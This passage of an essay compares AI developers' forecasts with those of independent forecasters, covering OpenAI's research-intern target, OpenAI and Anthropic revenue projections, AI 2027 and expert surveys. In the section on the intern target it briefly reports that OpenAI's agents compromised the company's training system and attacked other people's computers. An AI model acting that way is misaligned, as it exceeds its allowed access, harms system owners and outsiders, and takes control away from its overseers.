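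The agents' success rate on the tasks researchers gave them is more relevant evidence. OpenAI had an AI system estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would make the rates too high if the agents failed most of those tasks.

The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the work researchers delegated, and people still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

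#### The November figures

On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up with a new method of measurement and success rates for work done without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

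Success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, but the agents may have improved less than that, because researchers may have learned to give them more suitable work. The rates also varied greatly by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing code for running finished models.

Even in October, agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person up to a day, and the intern was supposed to do some tasks that take a few days. In the October figures, the success rate fell by about a quarter each time task length doubled. If that continued for two more doublings, agents would complete about 20 percent of tasks lasting two to four working days. This extrapolation is rough, and the September definition allows people to step in, which can raise the rate.

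Researchers found the agents useful. Given a hypothetical choice in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they described from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

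#### Could an outsider have called it a failure?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. Its writer thinks the figures are probably accurate but points out that nobody outside can check them. The larger problem is that the verdict depends on the rule, and OpenAI picked the rule at the end:

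| Rule for an "intern" | Verdict in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completes some tasks lasting a few days, with human direction | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Completes at least half of tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours, alone | Not met, at 35% in October |
| Handles whole work packages and reliably proposes follow-on experiments | Unknown, since OpenAI gave no success rate for this |
| Researchers prefer it to a human intern for most tasks | Met for at least one researcher, Brown |

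An outsider could therefore have reasonably called the intern a failure, but under OpenAI's definition it would have failed only if the agents could do none of the longer tasks, which seems unlikely given the November figures. OpenAI's agents have also produced mathematical research far beyond an intern's abilities, which outsiders can inspect. Such inspection matters because the results can contain errors. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing a large set of results in October, when a sign error undermined one of the arguments.

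The target seems to have been comfortably within reach. Brown preferred GPT-5.6 to an intern before the deadline. In July and August, OpenAI had to shut down and rebuild part of its training system after agents compromised it, and it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Despite these disruptions, OpenAI announced success in the first week of September.

An outside evaluator could have made the claim more credible. When METR assessed Anthropic, it was at least a separate organisation, although it measured the pace of progress rather than whether Anthropic had kept a promise, and it could not publish all its evidence.

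#### The researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI's next target has the same weakness. In 2025 Pachocki described the automated researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. In its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI described a researcher "that can work under human supervision". Adding supervision may be sensible, since the company's agents had attacked other people's computers that summer, but it could also make the target easier to meet.

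Kahn says the automated researcher would choose its own research questions and need less human help to run experiments. Going by the September figures, choosing questions is the part that OpenAI's researchers delegate least.

OpenAI could still write a better rule by publishing a set of research projects that would each take a skilled person a month, stating in advance how many the system must complete and with how much help, and letting outside researchers grade the results. Without something like this, OpenAI will probably be able to declare success in March 2028 whatever the system can do.

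### Which claims resemble beatable forecasts?

Altman's remarks before GPT-4 are the closest match. Other people expected too much, he lowered their expectations, and the product then did better than he had led them to expect. Customers judged the result, much as investors judge earnings against analysts' last forecasts. But the two clearest cases both involve Altman, who raised expectations before GPT-5, so they don't establish a general habit among developers.

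Release dates show the opposite of the analysts' pattern, since the typical product arrives late even when it was promised only weeks or months earlier. OpenAI's research intern target looks like a beatable forecast because the company met it on time and celebrated. However, OpenAI decided what counted as an intern when it announced that it had one, whereas analysts can't redefine earnings after a company reports them.

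## Do AI companies' revenue forecasts follow the analysts' pattern?

Revenue forecasts are the closest available comparison with the analysts' walk-down. Revenue is the only quantity that AI developers have forecast repeatedly, in numbers and at several horizons, as analysts do with earnings. OpenAI also has less freedom to decide what counts as revenue than it had with "research intern", which it defined itself.

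Revenue forecasts are only an indirect guide to the capabilities a company expects, because sales also depend on prices, rivals and how quickly customers change their habits. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, while its revenue did not grow. But a revenue forecast can still depend on capabilities improving. In April 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI expected its agents to bring in $3 billion that year and $29 billion in 2029, growth that would be hard to achieve unless the agents became much better.

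Anthropic's results for 2025 and 2026 come from its prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its annual and quarterly results only from press reports about what it told investors. Both companies have also announced some annualised figures themselves. Almost all the projections below, for both companies, come from similar press reports.

### Annual and annualised revenue

A company's annual revenue is what it takes in over a year. Its annualised revenue, or run rate, is its revenue over a recent period scaled up to a year. This is usually a month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), but the period can also be a quarter or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right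 When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, which would make its run rate partly a forecast.

The two measures are far apart when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), but its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion. If revenue grows at a steady pace and ends the year at *G* times its starting rate, then

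annual revenue = year-end run rate × (1 − 1/*G*) / ln *G*

A company that triples its sales over a year therefore takes in only about 61 percent of its year-end run rate.

In October 2025 a podcaster asked Altman how OpenAI could afford $1.4 trillion of commitments when its annual revenue was reportedly $13 billion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). He was right if he meant the run rate, but wrong if he meant the total for 2025, which turned out to be about $13.1 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said the run rate had passed $20 billion in 2025 (Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*).

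Confusing run rate with annual revenue can also distort the scoring of a forecast. In September 2024 OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. That was 11 percent below the year's actual revenue, but it looks 42 percent too low when compared with the $20 billion run rate.

### OpenAI's projections, by date

The table gives OpenAI's reported projections of its annual revenue, in billions of dollars.

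| Projection reported | For 2024 | For 2025 | For 2026 | For 2027 | For 2029 | For 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3.7 | 11.6 | | | 100 | |
| March–April 2025 | | 12.7 | | | 125 | |
| February 2026 | | | 30 | 62 | | Over 280 |
| December 2026 | | | | 105 | | |
| **Actual** | 3.7 | 13.1 | About 35 (estimate) | | | |

The September 2024 figures come from financial documents that The New York Times obtained. *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) and Asia Economy's *OpenAI Plans Aggressive Monthly Subscription Fee Increase... $44 After 5 Years* describe those documents. Quartz reported the increase to $12.7 billion, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion* reported the increase for 2029.

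Some of the later figures are less reliable. The projections for 2026 and 2027 and the precise 2025 result come from gentic.news' *OpenAI's Meteoric Rise* (2026), an AI-generated article. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes the newest projection as unverified.

The total for 2026 is an estimate because the year isn't over. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Landymore reports 50 percent growth from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $10 billion. OpenAI's annual run rate has since been about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, which brings the year to about $35 billion. Even if second-half revenue is a fifth lower than this estimate, the total would still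 just exceed the $30 billion that OpenAI projected in February.

### Projections that have come due

The next table also includes the only dated quarterly projection available for Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The company apparently made this projection during that quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company's prospectus later put actual revenue at $11.555 billion. The percentage error is the projection minus actual revenue, divided by actual revenue, so a negative number means the company underestimated its revenue.

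| Revenue projected | Date of projection | Months to end of period | Projection | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Before September 2024 | Unknown | $3.4bn (a target) | $3.7bn | −8% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | September 2024 | 3 | $3.7bn | $3.7bn | 0% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | September 2024 | 15 | $11.6bn | $13.1bn | −11% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | March 2025 | 9 | $12.7bn | $13.1bn | −3% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | February 2026 | 10 | $30bn | About $35bn | About −14% |
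| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Probably May 2026 | About 1 | $10.9bn | $11.6bn | −6% |

None of these projections was too high. OpenAI's projection for 2025 started below the result and rose towards it, whereas a walk-down starts above the result and falls below it. Starting and ending too low was also the most common path among the analysts whom Jensen and colleagues followed. OpenAI's near-term projections were mostly low enough to beat, which fits the near-term half of the hypothesis. The other half doesn't fit, because OpenAI's more distant projections for 2025 were even easier to beat.

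Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the same podcast as Altman that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen from it. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so he had an interest in saying this, but he had also seen more of its plans than the press had.

Anthropic's profits in the same quarter are harder to compare with its forecast. It had projected an operating profit of $559 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 19 percent, which would be about $2.2 billion. That measure leaves out pay in shares, and with all costs included Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of the year. It made about four times its projected profit only if the projection used the same adjusted measure.

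### How OpenAI's revenue "fell" by $20 billion

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. On 8 October, Axios corrected the figure to $50 billion in Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure came from information given to investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, and it counted revenue the way Anthropic does.

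Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they record sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. If a customer pays a provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so if the provider kept $30 (an invented figure) of a $100 sale, OpenAI would record $70. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

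Suppose a forecaster had predicted in the summer that OpenAI's run rate would be $60 billion in September. The forecast would be 14 percent too low under the definition that gives $70 billion and 20 percent too high under the one that gives $50 billion, so a scorer has to use whichever definition the forecaster had in mind.

### A near-term target that looks too high

Almost immediately after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). The forecast presumably used OpenAI's narrower definition, since OpenAI's run rate had already reached $70 billion under Anthropic's.

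By the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts this at about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal expectations, which were therefore about $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have reached $62.6 billion by the end of November, so OpenAI was probably planning on the same path it described to investors.

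To reach $70 billion, OpenAI's run rate would now have to grow by 40 percent in December. If it stays at $50 billion, the error will be +40 percent at a horizon of less than three months, far larger than any error in the table of annual projections. For 2026, OpenAI may then have done the reverse of a walk-down, with a forecast that was too low in February and another that was too high in October. (The February projection was for the whole year's revenue and the October one for the rate at its end, so the two are not successive forecasts of the same number.)

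*OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) calls the $70 billion a target, and a sales target can be deliberately ambitious. But OpenAI also had a reason to publish a high figure, because it had just fallen $20 billion short of investors' expectations. Unlike a listed company, it had no upcoming earnings announcement at which a low forecast would help it. It has since struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round.

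### What Amodei predicted for Anthropic

In December 2025 Amodei told a Fortune journalist that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". Fortune later called the forecast prophetic, and it was right, if anything too cautious about the date. Anthropic was still behind in the first quarter of 2026, with $4.7 billion to OpenAI's $5.7 billion, but in the second it took in $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The difference in accounting doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, because raising OpenAI's figure by 40 percent, as in the September comparison, gives only $9.4 billion.

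He had been slightly too optimistic about 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion that year. This fell short of the tenfold growth he had suggested, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026). If he meant growth over the calendar year, he was too high by 11 percent, which is a small miss for a forecast of such fast growth.

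### Projections to 2030

OpenAI has raised its long-range revenue projections, whereas analysts usually cut theirs. Its projection for 2029 rose from $100 billion to $125 billion in about seven months, and its projection for 2027 rose from $62 billion to $105 billion in less than a year. A change of definition could account for some of the 2027 increase, but probably not all of it. If the new figure counts partner sales in full, it would be about $75 billion under the narrower definition, which is still above $62 billion.

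Altman had been more optimistic in public than OpenAI's reported projections were. When the podcaster suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman interjected, "How about '27?" Nearly four months later, in February 2026, OpenAI was reportedly projecting only $62 billion for 2027. The two figures are compatible if Altman meant the run rate at the end of 2027. OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was about one and a half times its revenue for the year, and the same ratio in 2027 would give a run rate of roughly $95 billion.

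Judging by how fast other companies have grown, these projections were probably too optimistic. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found only seven American companies in fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, while OpenAI projected that it would take three or four.

No long-range projection has reached its target year, but OpenAI is ahead of its original path. Growing at a constant annual rate from $11.6 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2029 would have meant about $20 billion in 2026 and $34 billion in 2027. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is about $35 billion, which puts it roughly a year ahead. Anthropic seems to be further ahead of its own projections. The news site Aigazine mentions a projection of $70 billion, apparently for 2028, and Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion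 by the end of October 2026. If that is right, Anthropic's revenue would pass $70 billion in 2027 even without further growth.

The newest projection is much harder for OpenAI to meet. To take in $105 billion in 2027, it would have to average more than twice its current run rate that year.

### Two companies in one boom

The six projections in the table of errors concern only four outcomes, and these are not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products in the same market, and both benefited when demand for AI grew faster than almost anyone expected. You and Bye attribute much of the acceleration in 2026 to coding agents, which became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025. An honest forecast made before then would have been too low. Outsiders also underestimated the growth. In May 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) expected OpenAI to reach a run rate of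 $39 billion by the middle of 2027, but OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026.

Because of the boom, we also can't tell whether AI companies beat their forecasts through caution or luck. Patatoukas and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts had their largest errors in downturns, and AI companies have not had a downturn since they began making these projections. If analysts had published earnings forecasts only during an unexpected boom, their forecasts would probably have looked too pessimistic as well.

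The available forecasts are also a selected sample. The press sees only the projections that somebody leaks, and a company that falls far short of its projections may not survive long enough for anyone to compare them with its actual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most successful companies of their kind, so their forecasts may not be typical.

OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn could provide the first evidence of how an AI company revises its forecasts in a bad period. If growth stays slow, OpenAI will have to decide how quickly to cut its 2027 projection, and whether to cut it to a level it expects to beat. Anthropic went public in November, so analysts will now forecast its results every quarter. Researchers can then look for a walk-down in those forecasts and compare any guidance Anthropic gives with its later results.

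## Are developers less accurate than independent forecasters?

Developers usually expect faster progress than independent forecasters do, but they can still be closer to the truth. Suppose a developer predicts a capability in 12 months, a panel of outsiders predicts it in 60, and it arrives after 20. The developer's date is 8 months too early, but someone who distrusted it and planned around the panel's date would be 40 months too late.

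Enough has happened since November 2025 to settle parts of the disagreement that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found between experts and company leaders.

Few groups of forecasters are fully independent. Expert panels and surveys of researchers include people who work for AI companies, and one of the best-known outside forecasts drew on its writers' experience at OpenAI. The most clearly independent groups are the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

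### Todd's comparison

The broadest comparison so far is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against about 18 months of progress up to October 2026.

He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly the only group that overestimated it, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

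Several well-known predictions fit this rule. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months, and for merged code at Anthropic it probably took 15 to 18. OpenAI's forecast of significant discoveries doesn't fit, because it allowed about 26 months for something that took six or seven. The rule only lengthens forecasts, so it can't correct those that are already too long.

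Todd also scored his own forecasts from March 2025, when he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and sketched what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He counts about three of the expectations in that sketch as on track and three or four as too slow. He gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small improvements in low scores. On a steady exponential trend, a test score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent will later take the same amount of time to rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

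The comparison has serious weaknesses. Todd chose which of the leaders' statements to count, and "pretty well" is his own judgement of how the rule performed. The groups also answered different questions, since he grades superforecasters on test scores that nobody asked chief executives to forecast. He had an interest in the result too, because critics of his 2025 article had accused him of believing company hype.

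The biggest problem is that all the evidence comes from one period, in which AI progress sped up. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look accurate in such a period. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the AI leaders, even though neither group's forecasts had changed.

### Test scores one to three years ahead

Superforecasters' underestimates go back further than Todd's 18 months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. They made predictions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and tried to persuade each other.

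By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of them concerned AI's results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the eventual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad gold medal that AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. Yudkowsky had given the same achievement a probability of "at least 16%", about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

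The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

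A more optimistic group predicted AI progress a year ahead more accurately. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and received 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior, with very short timelines. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

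| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert's baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
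| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the average signed error was −6.6 points, so even these forecasters were slightly too pessimistic. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and much too pessimistic about Cybench.

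Some of the outside forecasters' accuracy came from OpenAI, which announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Forecasts became more accurate after the announcement. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24 percent on FrontierMath, reached by the end of 2024, already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

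The error on Cybench is interesting for a different reason. Many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since those would invite scrutiny. They were assuming the kind of caution about dangerous capabilities that the hypothesis predicts, and they assumed too much of it. (Epoch AI thinks others simply failed to extend the existing trend.)

The LEAP expert panel forecast slower progress than AI Digest's readers did. In August 2025 Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026.

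The panel also underestimated progress only months ahead. In the spring of 2026, its members forecast what METR's "time horizon" at an 80 percent success rate would be at the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

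### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest errors concern mathematics. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

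Todd reports that in a similar survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. The median had moved a few years later even as AI was getting closer. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey and about 28 years before the median date.

Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, but still later than it came. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

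Researchers may also have answered some of these questions without much thought. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* notes that respondents to a 2022 survey put several milestones about five years away, although ChatGPT met them within months, and says that at least one had already happened. People who don't know what AI can already do are unlikely to predict well what it will do in 2054.

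The wording of the question can also produce a late date. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people gave a median of December 2035 for an AI solving one of these problems. But the question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Someone who expected the proof in 2026 could reasonably have given a later date for meeting both conditions.

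### Outsiders on revenue

Outside forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. AI Digest's respondents expected $16 billion of annualised revenue for three companies, which was 47 percent too low. Their baseline was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

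Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have overestimated revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, and the most recent estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to roughly $130 billion.

Some critics of the industry did much worse. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu checked this against Meta's accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found that revenue rose 22 percent in 2025 and another 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited sceptic, so he may not be typical of sceptics in general.

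### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Not all outsiders underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because they thought it could take much longer.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final phase begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65 percent of the pace, it would begin after 32 months, around the end of 2027. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

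Individual predictions varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but it did not reach that valuation until October. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. Its revenue predictions were too low. It predicted $18 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for its largest company.

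The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75 percent, and taking their median gave 84 percent. In August the same group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including test scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from removing results that were slower than predicted.

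Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then found that they had become too pessimistic about the pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they started from METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic and calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level that the scenario reached five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. The change shows how quickly well-informed outsiders can go from overestimating progress to underestimating it, but METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario is now ahead of schedule.

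A pace of 65 to 75 percent means that events took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as AI 2027 predicted. Todd's rule for company leaders implies that events take one to three times as long as the leaders predict. On these rough figures, the leaders were somewhat more optimistic than the boldest outsiders, but made much smaller errors than AI researchers did about mathematics.

### Developers and outsiders on the same events

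Comparing forecasts of the same event made at about the same time is fairer, but there are only a few good examples. In one, from January 2025, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and that it might take a year or a year and a half. The optimists on the LEAP panel often cited this, while some of the other panelists dismissed such statements as corporate talk.

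| Event | Developer | Independent forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem | Hassabis, January 2025: in 12 to 18 months | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026, after 20 months, by OpenAI |
| Revenue growth in 2025 | OpenAI, September 2024: $11.6bn for the year | AI Digest's respondents, around New Year 2025: $16bn annualised for three companies | $13.1bn and $30.4bn |
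| AI writes 90 percent of code | Amodei, March 2025: by September 2025 | Redwood Research's author expected this to fail | Probably 9 to 12 months late for merged code at Anthropic |
| AI is smarter than any one human | Musk, April 2024: around the end of 2025 | Marcus offered to bet against it | Late by at least 11 months |
| AI works for eight hours alone | Schrittwieser, September 2025: by mid-2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026: by 2030, at 80 percent success | Depends on the success rate |
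| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic, March 2025: by about March 2027 | Redwood Research was sceptical | Open |

Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival solved the problem. If his prediction covered only his own team, he was too optimistic.

The revenue forecasts aren't quite comparable, because annualised revenue at the end of a year of fast growth is harder to predict than the year's total. Still, OpenAI underestimated by 11 percent and the outsiders by 47 percent. OpenAI also came closer than the outsiders on growth, expecting its revenue to rise 3.1-fold when it rose 3.5-fold.

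The independents did better on code and on Musk's prediction. But Redwood Research and Marcus were each responding to a particular claim they found implausible, whereas the surveyed researchers had to answer whatever they were asked. A sceptic who can choose which predictions to oppose should have a better record than a panel that can't. Marcus has also been wrong. He reportedly called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025.

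Schrittwieser gave no success rate, so he may have been right about what AI could sometimes do, while the panel was answering a harder question about what AI could do reliably. In May 2026, the best published figure at 80 percent success was still about three hours.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI matters most here. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic is the only AI company with an official timeline for AGI. Its forecast will also be one of the first long-range forecasts by a developer to reach its deadline.

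### Do independent forecasters have a horizon bias?

Independent forecasters seem to become more pessimistic about AI as the horizon lengthens. AI Digest's respondents, forecasting a year ahead, were only slightly too low on most tests. Superforecasters gave about a 10 percent chance to what happened three years later. AI researchers forecasting thirty years ahead were wrong by 28 years. If this pattern were real, outsiders' pessimism would explain much of the gap between their distant forecasts and those of developers.

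Forecasters' apparent tendency to predict distant capabilities too late may not be real, because the only distant forecasts that can be scored yet are those whose events came early. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need 17 years before it could physically install the wiring in a new house, and that forecast may prove too optimistic. The tournament's questions about test scores don't have this problem, because their dates were fixed in advance.

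The three groups also consist of different people, and this seems to have mattered more than the forecast horizon. Around New Year 2025, AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Eight months later, most of the LEAP panel predicted less than 32 percent by the end of 2026. These panelists expected a lower score even though they had more information and were forecasting a later date.

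Independent forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) examined forecasts on 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. It also describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Independent forecasters may therefore have underestimated progress mostly in the years after ChatGPT's release.

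A cleaner test would compare the same people's forecasts of the same quantity for several fixed dates. LEAP could provide one, since it asks about different years. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

Nobody can yet tell from people's near-term forecasts whose distant forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their views about long-term risks to humanity.

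Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are still far apart. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with 2050 as the median date if that happened. Superforecasters, who had raised their expectations more than experts since 2025, said 2047. Altman expects AGI by January 2029. Under a shared definition, his date would be closer than the experts' if AGI arrived before about mid-2039. But LEAP's definition is strict, requiring AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the desk work in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

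### Tests and the economy

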